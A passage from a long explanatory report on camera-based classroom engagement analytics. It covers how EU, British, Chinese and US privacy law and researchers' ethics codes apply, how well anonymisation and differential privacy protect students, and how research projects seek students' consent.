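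These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the package took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the package also added new prohibited practices but did not postpone the existing ban on emotion recognition.

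A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect generally has to follow them only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. At the end of 2026, the Act therefore either forbids a classroom camera system or imposes few duties on it, and most of the remaining legal limits come from data protection law.

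### One dashboard in three versions

Suppose a European university has one camera in a lecture hall for 100 students and can choose among three software settings. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, applies to all three settings in addition to the AI Act, because the camera records recognisable people.

The most intrusive setting shows an emotion label, such as "bored" or "interested", beside each student's name. Article 5(1)(f) bans this setting. Changing the display, for example by removing the names, would not make it legal, because the software would still infer the emotion of each person it filmed. Consent would not make it legal either, since the article has no exception for people who agree. If the software found the names by facial recognition, the university would also need a special justification under the GDPR, which treats biometric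 data as sensitive when an organisation uses them to identify a person uniquely.

Another setting reports that 62 per cent of heads are facing the board. If the software reports only that, it is detecting a movement and the ban probably does not apply. If the screen describes the same figure as "62 per cent attentive", the Commission's example suggests that the ban applies. A rule that depends on a caption may seem arbitrary, and a university could try to exploit it by removing the word and briefing its managers to read the number as attention. That would be risky, because the exclusion for visible movements ends when somebody uses them to infer emotions, and the system's purpose, marketing and instructions would all be evidence.

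The two laws also define biometric data differently. As the Commission notes, the AI Act's definition includes data derived from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, whether or not they can identify that person. Under the GDPR, such data are biometric only if the processing makes unique identification possible, so a head angle that no one uses for recognition is ordinary personal data. The university still needs a legal ground for processing it. It must also explain the purpose, collect no more than it needs, delete the data on time and, for systematic monitoring of this kind, usually assess the risks before it starts. If the database keeps a series of angles for each body, a student who can show which body is hers may be entitled to a copy, even though the lecturer sees only one percentage.

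In the least intrusive setting, the software only counts the people in the room, giving a number such as 83. It infers no feelings or attitudes, and the number identifies no one. Data protection law still applies to the images used to produce the count, however briefly the system holds them. The university must show that it needs a camera when a lecturer could count the rows or a door sensor could count people entering. Leiden University said its cameras only counted people, but it still gave them up over privacy concerns.

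Under the GDPR, a university that collected images to count people must check whether measuring head direction is compatible with that purpose, inform students and reassess the risks before using the images for the new purpose. These requirements are the main legal protection against function creep, but they only work if someone notices that the setting has changed.

### Why a pupil's consent may not count

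A signed form may not make a camera system lawful, though schools often assume it does. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is freely given. According to the regulation's recitals, organisations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly when the organisation is a public authority. Because a school has power over its pupils, it may be unable to tell whether those who consent actually agree.

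In 2019, Sweden's regulator applied this principle to Anderstorp upper secondary school in Skellefteå, which had used a camera and facial recognition for a few weeks to register 22 students as they came to class. IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school* reports that calling the register took about ten minutes per class, and that the school board claimed automating it would save 17,280 hours of work.

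The board argued that students and their guardians had consented, and that anyone who did not want to take part had stayed out. The regulator decided that the consent was invalid because of the imbalance between the students and the school. It fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), according to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). It also found that the school had unlawfully processed sensitive biometric data, had not assessed the risks adequately, and should have consulted the regulator first. Enforcement Tracker's *School in Skellefteå* also lists a breach of data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect only what its purpose requires, and taking attendance does not require recording faces.

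The Skellefteå case concerned facial recognition, so its findings on sensitive data do not directly apply to a system that only measures head direction, but its reasoning on consent does apply. An engagement camera is harder to justify than an attendance camera in one respect, because schools need an attendance record and already keep one, while few need a continuous estimate of where pupils are looking.

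In October 2019 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to plans for facial recognition gates at two secondary schools in Nice and Marseille because staff with badges could do the job. A court in Marseille cancelled the project the following year and also doubted that pupils could consent freely. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over software that filmed students during remote exams and flagged suspicious behaviour. The regulator held that the students, though adults, were in no position to refuse.

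These decisions do not amount to a general European ban. A campaigner quoted in Biometric Update's *England updates guidance, not legislation for biometrics use in schools* (2022) said that Sweden, France and Bulgaria had banned facial recognition in schools and that Poland had banned fingerprint readers. But in Sweden and France, the authorities had ruled on particular projects. In Poland, the regulator fined a school in Gdańsk for using pupils' fingerprints in its canteen, although their parents had consented in writing, and a Warsaw court overturned the fine in August 2020.

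Consent can work in a school if pupils can refuse without being disadvantaged. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, gives the example of a school that asks to print pupils' photographs in a magazine. A pupil can say no and still receive the same education. This choice is much harder to offer when a camera films a compulsory lesson, because anyone who refuses needs an equivalent class elsewhere or a seat out of the camera's view.

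If it cannot rely on consent, a public school or university can try to show that the processing is necessary for a task that the law gives it. Proving this is difficult because the evidence that dashboards improve teaching is thin.

### Britain's rules focus on identity

Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent ban on emotion recognition in schools, but it kept its own version of the GDPR. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 gives pupils in England and Wales extra protection when schools use biometric systems to recognise them.

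The Department for Education's *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (2026), updated in June, explains these duties to schools and colleges in England. A school must notify parents before it takes the biometric data of anyone under 18, and at least one parent must consent in writing. The school cannot process the data if another parent objects in writing or if the pupil refuses, whatever the pupil's age and whether or not the refusal is in writing. It must then offer an alternative that leaves the pupil no worse off.

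The guidance is strictest on live facial recognition, which scans everyone within range of a camera. The Department for Education considers this "not appropriate" in schools and colleges, because they would struggle to justify it as fair, necessary, proportionate or lawful. A wall camera that identified each pupil in a class by name would work in much the same way.

These protections apply only when a school uses biometric data to identify someone uniquely. The Department for Education explains that the data otherwise count as ordinary personal data. Parents therefore have no special right to veto a system that estimates each unnamed pupil's attention from head direction. The school must still follow the ordinary rules on purpose, necessity, accuracy and storage, and carry out an impact assessment if the risk is high. The department's guidance is not law, and it does not cover universities,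 whose students are mostly adults.

In July 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for introducing facial recognition for canteen payments without first assessing the risks. The school had told parents to return a slip if they did not want their child to take part, and treated silence as consent. Most pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, so this also took the choice away from them. In 2022 the ICO warned organisations that emotion analysis technology was immature and might discriminate, but it did not prohibit it.

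### China's rules on faces

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, sets strict rules on facial data, at least on paper. It classes biometric data as sensitive, so an organisation may process it only for a specific purpose and when there is sufficient need, and normally has to obtain separate consent instead of including the request in general terms. All personal information about children under 14 is also sensitive, and processing it requires a parent's consent.

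More detailed rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations must choose the method that least affects people's rights, and may not make face scanning the only way to verify identity if another method would work. They must offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who declines. Facial data should normally stay on the device that collected them, and the organisation must assess the impact beforehand. Anyone who stores the facial data of 100,000 people must register with the authorities, which could include a large university with several years of records.

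A university that used wall cameras to take attendance by facial recognition would have to meet all these conditions. But the 2025 rules define facial recognition as identifying a person, so they do not clearly cover software that counts heads or calculates a heads-up rate without naming anyone. This helps explain why the argument at Nanjing University focused so much on whether the system recognised faces. The general law on personal information would still protect students who can be identified from the video, but it sets no specific standard for estimates of attention.

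China Pharmaceutical University, also in Nanjing, had earlier tried out facial recognition at its gates and in classrooms. In September 2019, after that trial, a senior official at the education ministry said the ministry would restrict and regulate such uses.

### A patchwork in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of the GDPR or the EU ban. The main federal law on student data, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), gives parents, and later the students themselves, a right to see education records and some control over their disclosure. Stored video or scores can count as education records if they relate directly to a student and the school keeps them. But FERPA mainly restricts disclosure outside the institution. It does not require a school to ask permission before installing a camera, and schools may share records with a supplier that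 does work for them. A separate law protects children under 13 online, and regulators extended it to biometric identifiers in 2025. Congress wrote that law for websites and apps, so it is unclear whether it applies to a camera on a classroom wall.

State laws can be much stricter. Florida has prohibited its public schools from collecting pupils' biometric information since 2014. The law's definition includes behavioural as well as physical characteristics that belong to a single person, so it might cover a stored record of one pupil's movements as well as a face scan. New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools in September 2023 but let districts decide whether to use other biometric technology.

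Illinois has the best-known biometric privacy law in the country. Private companies must get a written release before they scan the geometry of someone's face, and individuals can sue companies that do not. But the law exempts state and local government, including public schools. Courts have also dismissed claims against several private universities over exam-monitoring software, because the law exempts financial institutions and the universities handle student loans.

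### The codes researchers wrote for themselves

Learning analytics researchers began writing rules before most of these laws existed. Soon afterwards, inBloom, a $100 million American platform for sharing school data, lost public confidence and closed over privacy concerns (Drachsler, 2023, *Towards Highly Informative Learning Analytics*). The three best-known codes come from Britain, South Africa and the Netherlands.

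In *Learning Analytics* (2013), Slade and Prinsloo proposed six principles for universities. They wanted institutions to treat analytics as a moral practice and students as collaborators, to accept that a student's identity changes over time, to recognize that student success has many causes, and to be transparent. The last principle is that higher education must not ignore the data it holds, so the framework regulates analytics without discouraging their use.

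In 2015 Jisc, a not-for-profit body that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, published its *Code of practice for learning analytics*, which gives institutions practical duties. In 2016 Hendrik Drachsler and Wolfgang Greller published DELICATE, an eight-point checklist. Ferguson (2021), in *Responsible use of learning analytics to improve the university experience*, lists the eight points as determination, explanation, legitimation, involvement, consent, anonymisation, technical issues and external issues.

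| | Slade and Prinsloo | Jisc | DELICATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell students what the data are for and under what conditions the institution will use them | Set objectives and limits beforehand; use analytics to support learning, not to grade it | Decide why the institution wants analytics and what they add, then explain this openly |
| Consent | Obtain informed consent and renew it regularly | Ask before using sensitive data and, normally, before acting on a result | Ask before collecting data, and let people withdraw without consequences |
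| Access | Show students their own data and who else can see them | Admit only staff with a legitimate need; show students the labels attached to them | State who has access and check regularly who uses it |
| Retention | Agree an expiry date and let students request deletion | Keep data for defined periods; on request, destroy or anonymise them, apart from records such as grades | State how long the institution will store the data |

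The codes differ most on consent. Slade and Prinsloo would let students opt out of personalised support, but not of anonymous reporting to regulators and funders, where they think the benefit to the majority comes first. Jisc normally expects a university to ask for consent when it proposes a specific intervention, after it has collected and analysed the data. The DELICATE checklist is the strictest because it calls for a decision before collection starts. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the Skellefteå ruling, because a school can follow the checklist's advice on consent carefully and still not obtain legally valid consent.

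### What the codes leave open for cameras

Slade worked at the Open University and Prinsloo at the University of South Africa, both of which teach mainly at a distance. Their framework and Jisc's code deal chiefly with records from online learning systems, but much of what they say applies equally well to cameras. Jisc's rule against using analytics as assessment would prohibit marks for looking attentive. The code also tells institutions to ensure that students who know they are monitored are not discouraged from taking part and that their wellbeing is not harmed. Pupils at Hangzhou No. 11 described these effects. Slade and Prinsloo cite a 2006 study in which students changed what they discussed online, and how they wrote, once they knew their institution was watching.

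Other provisions fit classroom cameras poorly. A university can leave one student's account out of an analysis of log files, but a camera films everyone in the room. Jisc suggests asking for consent at the point of intervention, which is too late for a student who objects to being filmed.

Cameras also make the right to correct errors harder to exercise. A log entry showing that a student opened a file at 10.20 is either right or wrong, but if a camera system estimates that she was inattentive at 10.20, she can challenge the estimate only by looking at the video. A careful institution will already have deleted the video to protect her. If the institution has kept it, showing it to her may expose her classmates. The codes ask for both short retention and meaningful access, and these can conflict when cameras are used.

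Rules on retention need more precise terms than "data". An institution might keep the video, the stick figures, the head angles and the final percentage from one lecture for different lengths of time, so a promise to delete the video does not cover the percentage. A code for cameras would need to set an expiry date for each.

Researchers have revised and extended the codes, though mostly in other directions. Drachsler presents a version of DELICATE adjusted to the GDPR, and mentions that the Open University, the University of Edinburgh and Goethe University Frankfurt have written their own policies. Rodríguez-Triana, Martínez-Monés and Villagrá-Sobrino proposed changes to Jisc's code for schools in *Learning analytics in small-scale teacher-led innovations* (2016), since the original was for universities and colleges. They note that teachers who want an informed picture of learning need to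 identify students across several platforms and gather as much data as possible, which conflicts with keeping data collection to a minimum. Camera projects face the same difficulty. Jisc added a separate code for wellbeing and mental health analytics in 2020.

Ferguson writes that responsible analytics once centred on privacy, data protection and anonymity, but now also has to address equality, control of data, and whether students and teachers know enough to give or withhold consent. She would like important decisions on the ethical use of data to be made regionally or nationally, so that universities apply the same principles. For now, a university can adopt one of these codes, change it or ignore it, and a student whose university breaks its own policy has to rely on the complaints procedure or data protection law.

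## Can classroom video be analysed without identifying students?

Learning analytics researchers who want to keep using cameras have tried to build privacy into the software, so that students depend less on whether a school follows a code of practice. Names and faces are fairly easy to remove, but it is much harder to hide students' identities from someone who knows the class. A teacher with a seating plan, for example, can often work out whose data are on the screen.

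Xiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Region-Level Classroom Engagement Analytics for Teacher Reflection*, combine four privacy measures in one system. Their software obscures students' heads, uses a model trained to ignore students' identities, reports on areas of the room instead of individuals, and adds random noise to the figures before a teacher sees them. They ran it on 21 short clips from an existing collection of classroom video and on one 13-minute stretch of teaching, and showed the results to four middle school teachers. The teachers' responses suggest that the system's timelines and heatmaps can point to moments and parts of the room worth reviewing.

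This small trial tested whether the displays are useful. Testing whether the measures conceal students requires trying to identify those students. Other researchers have tried this with several of the techniques and have often succeeded. Each measure acts at a different stage between the camera and the screen, and students can still be identified at any stage that a measure does not cover.

### Processing video on site and deleting it

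A computer in the building can analyse video in memory and then discard it, leaving no recording to leak. Li (2026), in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, tried this in one session with ten students. A single workstation found and tracked the students' faces and estimated engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration, taking less than a tenth of a second per student. It sent nothing to other machines and stored no video or pictures of faces.

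Processing video on site does not in itself make the estimates worse, provided the school can afford a fast enough computer, but the estimates are harder to check once the video is gone. An experienced instructor found Li's engagement and boredom results interpretable, but Li has not yet measured how well they agree with human raters. Nobody can now rate that session from video, because the video no longer exists.

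Li's system recorded each student's estimated states through the session under a number instead of a name, and the instructor controlled the list matching numbers to students. Replacing names with reversible codes is called pseudonymisation, and European law still treats the result as personal data.

The pipeline that Platt and colleagues are piloting also deletes its video frames after extracting the coordinates that it sends to a language model. The project's web page, Virginia Tech's *Multimodal Classroom Evaluation*, presents this as built into the architecture, so that no identifiable images can remain however the system is configured. But the process starts when an instructor uploads a recording, and the system does not delete a copy on the instructor's laptop. The dashboard also points instructors to particular time windows so they can verify the language model's summaries. Unless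 they kept the recording, they can check a summary only against the stored coordinates or their memory of the lecture.

Developers also need video to train their models, and usually collect it in one place. Federated learning avoids pooling the video by training a copy of the model wherever the data are stored and sending only the trained copies to a central server, which combines them. *Safeguarding Privacy* (Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to detect mind wandering and disengagement in online lectures, where each student has their own computer and webcam.

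A classroom camera films everybody at once, so the school is the natural unit for federated learning. *Comparison of Privacy Enhancing Technologies PETs* (2026), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, describes federated learning in education this way, with each school or district keeping its own data. This protects students from the developer and other schools, but does not limit what their own school can see.

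### Keeping only stick figures and gaze points

Platt and colleagues reduce each person to a stick figure of 25 body points and an estimate of where the person is looking. This removes skin colour, hair, clothes and the room, but also objects that give a posture its meaning, such as a pen or phone in the hand. The loss of accuracy can be small for some purposes. Platt and colleagues cite an earlier system that recognised actions from stick figures with 94 per cent accuracy. But their own system left many postures unclassified, because part of the body was hidden or the software could not locate the joints with enough confidence.

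Virginia Tech says the language model's input contains no identifiable information. Experiments on other collections of stick figures suggest that this is too optimistic. In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained three standard programs to identify the person in a short sequence of stick figures. With 40 people to choose from, the programs picked the right one 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. The right person was among their top five choices 97 per cent of the time. Programs trained to tell men from women were right 87 per cent of the time, even for people who were not in the training data.

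A stick figure preserves a person's distinctive body proportions, such as limb length, and distinctive habits of movement. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified 55,541 virtual reality users with 94 per cent accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movement. The head and hands are also the parts of a seated student most visible to a classroom camera.

These figures probably overstate the risk from movement alone in a lecture. The 40 people in Moon and colleagues' study performed set actions in front of sensors that recorded each joint in three dimensions, whereas students sit behind desks and an ordinary camera records them in two. But an attacker in a school has a class register, which often has fewer than 40 names, and a shorter list makes each student easier to identify.

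An attacker with a seating plan could identify students from stick figures without recognising their movements, because the figures keep their position in the picture. Sümer, Gerjets and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Anonymisation of Visual and Audio Data in Classroom Studies*, found that position alone was enough for their software to follow faces through a classroom scene. A developer could store each figure's body points relative to its neck and discard its location, but the system could then no longer draw a map of the room.

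Deleting the links between frames does little to prevent students from being tracked. In *Tracking Individuals in Classroom Videos via Post-Processing Openpose Data*, Hur and Bosch (2022) worked with 67 videos of mathematics classes and developed a simple method for following individuals by processing the stick figures that OpenPose had extracted. Anyone with the unconnected stick figures from a lesson can therefore try to join them into one sequence per student.

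### Blurring or replacing faces

Platt and colleagues' software blurs every face before it does anything else. This protects students if someone sees an intermediate file, but it adds little because the software deletes the frames soon afterwards. Hiding faces matters much more when researchers have to keep the video, for example so that people can rate it by hand.

Blurring also protects students' identities less than it appears to. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026), in *StablePrivacy*, point out that modern software can sometimes reverse it, and that people remain recognisable from their clothes, hair, body shape and accessories. A classmate could recognise a student from a familiar jacket alone. Blurring also removes the facial detail that software needs to estimate expression, and makes gaze harder to judge.

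Some students do not consent to being filmed for classroom research, and researchers usually move them out of the camera's view, which disrupts the class. Sümer and colleagues (2020) proposed filming everybody and then removing these students from the footage within a few hours, or a day at most. Their software detects faces, joins them into tracks, compares each track with a sample image of the student to be removed, and blurs or blacks out the matches. They tested it on about six and a half hours of lessons from YouTube, looking for 14 people, and it separated the right faces from the others with an AUC of .95.

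Like any opt-out that relies on facial recognition, the method has to recognise the student who refused. The team acknowledges that a person must also check the result, because no such program is completely accurate. If the student's face is left visible for even one second, viewers can work out who the blurred figure is in the rest of the recording. Hiding every face requires no recognition and leaves no list of people who refused, but it makes the data on everyone else less useful.

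The team distinguishes four levels of anonymisation, each including the ones before it:

1. Replace names in questionnaires and other personal data with codes.
2. Hide faces in the video and remove the person's speech from the sound.
3. Hide features such as hair, posture and gestures.
4. Remove identifying information from what anybody says, including the names of students and the school.

The fourth level addresses identification that image processing cannot prevent, since a teacher may call on a blurred, silent student by name. The third level removes much of the information an engagement classifier uses.

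Replacing a face with an artificial one keeps the video looking natural. Sümer and colleagues decided against it in 2020 because the generated faces flickered between identities, which would distract viewers, and did not reliably keep the original expression. A program that estimated interest from such a face would partly be measuring expressions introduced by the image generator.

Bharadwaj and colleagues have since reduced the flicker. Their software replaces the whole body and uses information from the previous frame to keep the invented person's appearance consistent. It copies the original pose to keep the video useful for tasks such as recognising actions, so a student's way of moving may remain in the video. The researchers acknowledge that the part of the software that preserves useful detail also keeps some of the type and colour of the clothing, which programs for recognising people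 rely on.

### Training a model to ignore identity

Even if the software obscures students' heads, an engagement model can learn to tell them apart by clothes or build, and this can influence its estimates. Goyal and colleagues found that one general-purpose model grouped images by student instead of by engagement. Xiang and colleagues use adversarial training to discourage this.

A neural network can be trained to estimate engagement while making students harder to identify. It has a shared part, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and two branches that use those numbers. One branch estimates engagement, and the other predicts which student is shown. In ordinary training, each branch sends back corrections that make the shared part more useful to it. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the identity branch's corrections, so they change the shared part in ways that make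 students harder to identify. The engagement branch's corrections still train the shared part to keep the information that branch needs.

The model loses some information that would have improved its results. The Tübingen classifiers improved when researchers supplied labelled examples of each pupil, which a model that cannot tell pupils apart cannot use. The protection also depends on how well the identity branch recognises people. A weak branch may fail to identify pupils even though the shared part still contains enough information for a better program to name them.

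Carr and colleagues applied the same idea to stick figures and measured how much identifying information remained. Their system, MIRAGE, slightly adjusts the body points in each frame, based on that frame and the earlier ones. It has learned to make adjustments that hide the person but keep the action recognisable. They compared it with Moon and colleagues' method, which adjusts each frame separately, and with retargeting, which transfers a person's movements onto another body. For each method, they trained new programs on the altered data to identify the 40 people and recognise their actions.

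| Stick figures | Clips in which the program named the right person | Clips in which a program recognised the action |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Retargeting | 12.2% | 55.4% |

Retargeting hides people best, but it loses more than a third of the correctly recognised actions. The strongest attacking program identified 49.3 per cent of clips, so the MIRAGE figure is not the worst case. Carr and colleagues conclude that their system "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize". They also found that the risk varied between people. Students who move unusually, perhaps because of a disability, might be among the easiest to identify.

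These results depend heavily on the attacker. When Carr and colleagues used identification programs trained only on unaltered stick figures, as an attacker unaware of the anonymisation would, the programs named the right person in 10.4 per cent of MIRAGE's clips. An attacker who has the anonymising software can run known recordings through it and train on the output, which raises the figure above 40 per cent. Moon and colleagues reported a dramatic fall in identification, but they tested their method with programs trained beforehand. The table shows a fall of six percentage points against a program trained on the output.

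The same caution applies to the fall in identification from 68 to 8 per cent that Platt and colleagues cite in support of stick figures. That result comes from *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024), which describes software that separates a person's movement from their build and substitutes the build of a dummy skeleton. Carr and colleagues tried two earlier retargeting methods from their own group and found that existing programs recognised at most 5 per cent of the actions in the output. Platt and colleagues do not describe such a step in their own pipeline, and their language model receives the original coordinates.

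### Reporting by region or class

Xiang and colleagues' display shows areas of the classroom instead of individual scores, so a teacher might see that the back left corner became quieter ten minutes into the lesson. Sümer and colleagues also recommended shifting the focus from individual students to the whole class, and noted that a system need not link scores to particular students.

A regional display does not show the teacher how individual students are doing, which some students would consider an advantage. In a region of eight students, one who has given up entirely lowers the average by at most an eighth, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Vendors often promise to find the student who needs help, and a regional display cannot do that.

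Averages can also reveal an individual student's score. Suppose a live display gives a region of eight students an average score of 0.60, and the average changes to 0.66 when one student leaves the room. The eight scores added up to 4.8 and the remaining seven add up to about 4.6, so the student who left had a score of about 0.2. Anyone who saw the display and noticed the student leave could work this out, as long as the other scores stayed roughly the same. A rule against showing groups of fewer than, say, five students would not prevent this.

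Students in small groups can also be identified without their names. Martinez-Maldonado, Echeverria and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learnt from a Multimodal Learning Analytics Deployment In-the-wild*, warn that replacing names with numbers or colours may not hide anyone when a group looks at its own data, because classmates know what happened. In the nursing classes they studied, teams of four students practised on manikins while others watched, and each student had a colour based on their role. Anyone who had seen the exercise could tell who the yellow nurse was. Similarly, a region at the edge of a lecture hall may contain only one or two people, in which case a heatmap effectively identifies them.

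### Adding noise to published figures

Differential privacy addresses the problem of the student who leaves the room by setting a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can reveal about any one person. Suppose two versions of a lesson are identical except for one student's score. A method of publishing figures satisfies differential privacy at level epsilon if no result is more than e^epsilon times as likely under one version as under the other, where e is about 2.72. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy.

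Suppose someone knows every other score in the region and thinks the remaining student is equally likely to have scored 0 or 1. If epsilon is 1, the published figure could make that person at most 73 per cent sure of the student's score. Without noise, they could work it out exactly.

The Laplace mechanism, which Xiang and colleagues use, adds a random number to the true figure before anybody sees it. The number comes from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, follows from a simple formula:

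noise scale = sensitivity ÷ epsilon

Sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the figure. In a region of 8 students with scores between 0 and 1, one student can move the average by at most 1/8, so the sensitivity is 0.125. If epsilon is 1, the noise scale is also 0.125, and the published average would fall within 0.1 of the true one about 55 per cent of the time. A teacher could tell a very engaged region from a very disengaged one, but could not rely on smaller differences.

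That applies to a single figure for the whole lesson. A live display publishes many figures, and anyone who collects them can average out much of the noise. The privacy losses therefore add up, a rule known as sequential composition. *On the Practicality of Differential Privacy for Knowledge Tracing* applies this rule to software that estimates what students know. If a school wants a total epsilon of 1 over a 45-minute lesson with an update every minute, each update gets an epsilon of only 1/45. The noise scale then rises to 0.125 × 45, or about 5.6, for a score that cannot go above 1.

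Such a display would be useless. If the region's true average were 0.6, about nine readings in ten would fall below 0 or above 1. Software that rounded these impossible readings to the nearest possible value would jump between 0 and 100 per cent almost at random.

Larger groups and fewer reports help, as these noise scales for a total epsilon of 1 per lesson show.

| Students in the group | One figure per lesson | Three figures | 45 figures |
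|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.225 |

A single end-of-lesson figure for a class of 30 would be accurate enough for most purposes, since the noise would probably be smaller than the engagement software's own errors. Minute-by-minute figures are inaccurate even for a lecture hall of 200. Looser versions of differential privacy, which allow a very small chance that the privacy limit fails, need less noise for repeated figures, but still far too much for a useful live display for eight students.

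FPF reaches a similar judgement without the calculations. It recommends differential privacy for patterns across large groups and warns that the technique can distort results for small ones. FPF's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies for Education Researchers* (2026) says that every privacy technique reduces precision, and that the acceptable loss depends partly on what decisions people will make with the results. A lecturer deciding whether to shorten an explanation can tolerate more error than a manager comparing staff.

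Privacy losses also accumulate over a term. If a school uses an epsilon of 1 for every lesson, the total for the same class is 30 after 30 lessons. The guarantee's bound is then e to the power of 30, or about ten trillion, which is too loose to mean anything, so a school that advertises its epsilon ought to explain what period it covers.

### What the operator can undo

Adding noise protects the published figure, but the exact scores may still be in the database. Most of these measures protect students from outsiders and assume that the organisation with the camera is honest. Carr and colleagues explicitly exclude from their analysis any attacker who sees the original stream or controls the organisation that collects it. But Han and colleagues found that, in a school, that organisation is often the one students worry about.

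An operator can often switch individual reporting back on, because the software usually estimates each student's engagement before averaging the results. Platt and colleagues' dashboard already displays a timeline for each student, although it has no faces or names.

Other protections are harder to reverse. Nobody can recover overwritten frames, although an operator could start saving new ones the next day. A network trained to ignore identity cannot easily be used to identify people, but the operator could install a different one on the same cameras. Metrics defined only for a group, such as synchronised head turns, leave no individual scores to switch on, though the software may still track each head to calculate them.

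A school could reduce the risk by installing a device that calculates only the regional average, overwrites everything else and does not let staff change the software. Someone outside the school would still have to check that it works this way, because students cannot tell what the software is doing by looking at the camera.

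## How do research projects seek consent and consult the people they record?

Students who cannot check a system depend on what a project tells them and asks them before it starts recording. Consent is a person's decision about whether a project may record them. Consultation means asking people, before and during a system's design, what it should do or whether it should exist. The projects with the fullest published accounts mostly asked students for consent and consulted teachers.

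### What happens to a student who says no

For the Tübingen study, Sümer and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee and written consent from teachers and parents. Students who did not want to appear on video attended a parallel lesson on the same content. This arrangement requires someone to teach the extra lesson, and the whole class can see who has left. A school could probably manage it for a six-week study, but hardly for cameras that run every day.

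*When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (2026) reports on an online course that monitors learners through their cameras and microphones. Learners must accept a consent form and a monitoring declaration before the first video plays, so anyone who refuses cannot take the course. The researchers relied on this enrolment consent to analyse the platform's records, with pseudonyms in place of names. They acknowledge that they did not ask for separate consent to the research and that no institutional ethics board reviewed it. Clicking "accept" to start a course is weak evidence that someone is willing to be a research subject.

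*NaMemo2* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese project that uses facial recognition to show a lecturer the names of the students in front of them. Students decided whether to upload photographs of their faces and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also set a marker that showed the lecturer how willing they were to answer questions. In a four-week trial with four classes, 118 students (71 per cent) uploaded photographs.

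All 161 students took part in an earlier trial of the system. The researchers had deliberately chosen a teacher who got on well with the students, and the teacher helped to persuade them. The two trials differed in other ways, but it is hard to know how freely the students all agreed when a popular teacher had asked them to. In the later trial, the camera still scanned the whole room, so students who did not upload photographs kept only their names off the screen.

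### Consent when classmates can see the data

The most detailed account of consent in practice comes from Monash University in Australia, where Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues worked with 399 nursing students and 17 teachers in 2021 and 2022. During team exercises with manikins, cameras recorded the room and students wore a microphone, a position sensor and a wristband that recorded body signals. Students could decline to wear the sensors and still take part, which is much easier than moving to another lesson, but wall cameras do not let students opt out this way.

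In 2021, when the team only collected data, 261 of the 461 students on the course (57 per cent) consented. In 2022, when it also displayed the results to the class, 138 of 358 (39 per cent) consented. Some students only watched the exercise, so the consent rate among those who took a nurse's role was probably higher. The course, teachers and lesson plan were almost the same in both years, so they probably don't explain the fall.

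In 2021 students received a printed consent form and a researcher spoke to them briefly. In 2022 the team first sent out an online form and a video as preparation for class, but many students never opened them. Students also had to sign an online confidentiality agreement for the course, which one researcher thought caused confusion. One teacher suspected that students were simply more burnt out than the year before. The team went back to a talk of one or two minutes before class.

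The other change was the dashboard, which appeared on the main classroom screen immediately after each exercise and showed where each team member had stood and how much they had talked. Colours replaced names, but classmates had just watched the exercise and could easily tell who was who. Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues suspect that students were willing to contribute data but unsure about seeing them on a screen in front of the class. All 20 students the team interviewed from the first year had agreed to share data for education as long as nobody outside their class could identify them. Half thought that only the students who had produced the data would benefit from looking at them.

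The team could not interview anyone who had declined, so nobody knows which explanation is right. Most research on consent has this gap, because the people who could best explain a refusal do not take part.

One student's refusal also affected the rest of the team, because the charts left out part of the teamwork if only three of the four wore sensors. One chart puzzled a teacher until a student pointed out that one person's data were missing. Teachers strongly preferred complete data, and a student who knows this may find it harder to refuse.

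The senior teachers proposed building the sensing into every exercise, so that all students would have the same opportunity to learn from it. Students would consent only to the researchers keeping their data, and without that consent the system would delete the data straight after class. Prompt deletion would prevent a lasting profile, and no student would stand out because their colour was missing from the screen. But students who dislike seeing their movements on the classroom screen would lose the right to refuse the display, and the display may have been what put students off in 2022.

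### Whether students know what they have agreed to

Even students who consent may misunderstand what a project records. All 20 students interviewed at Monash remembered the wristband, the microphone and the position sensor, but only two realised that the team had also recorded video. Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues think this may be because teachers there routinely film such exercises. A familiar camera on the wall is easier to forget than a sensor that students have to put on.

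One of the Monash researchers thought that explaining the sensors and charts in detail had reduced the number of volunteers, while a very simple explanation had led several students to withdraw. The team recommends explaining the study in person, so that students can ask questions, and replacing words such as "multimodal" with "audio, position and health data".

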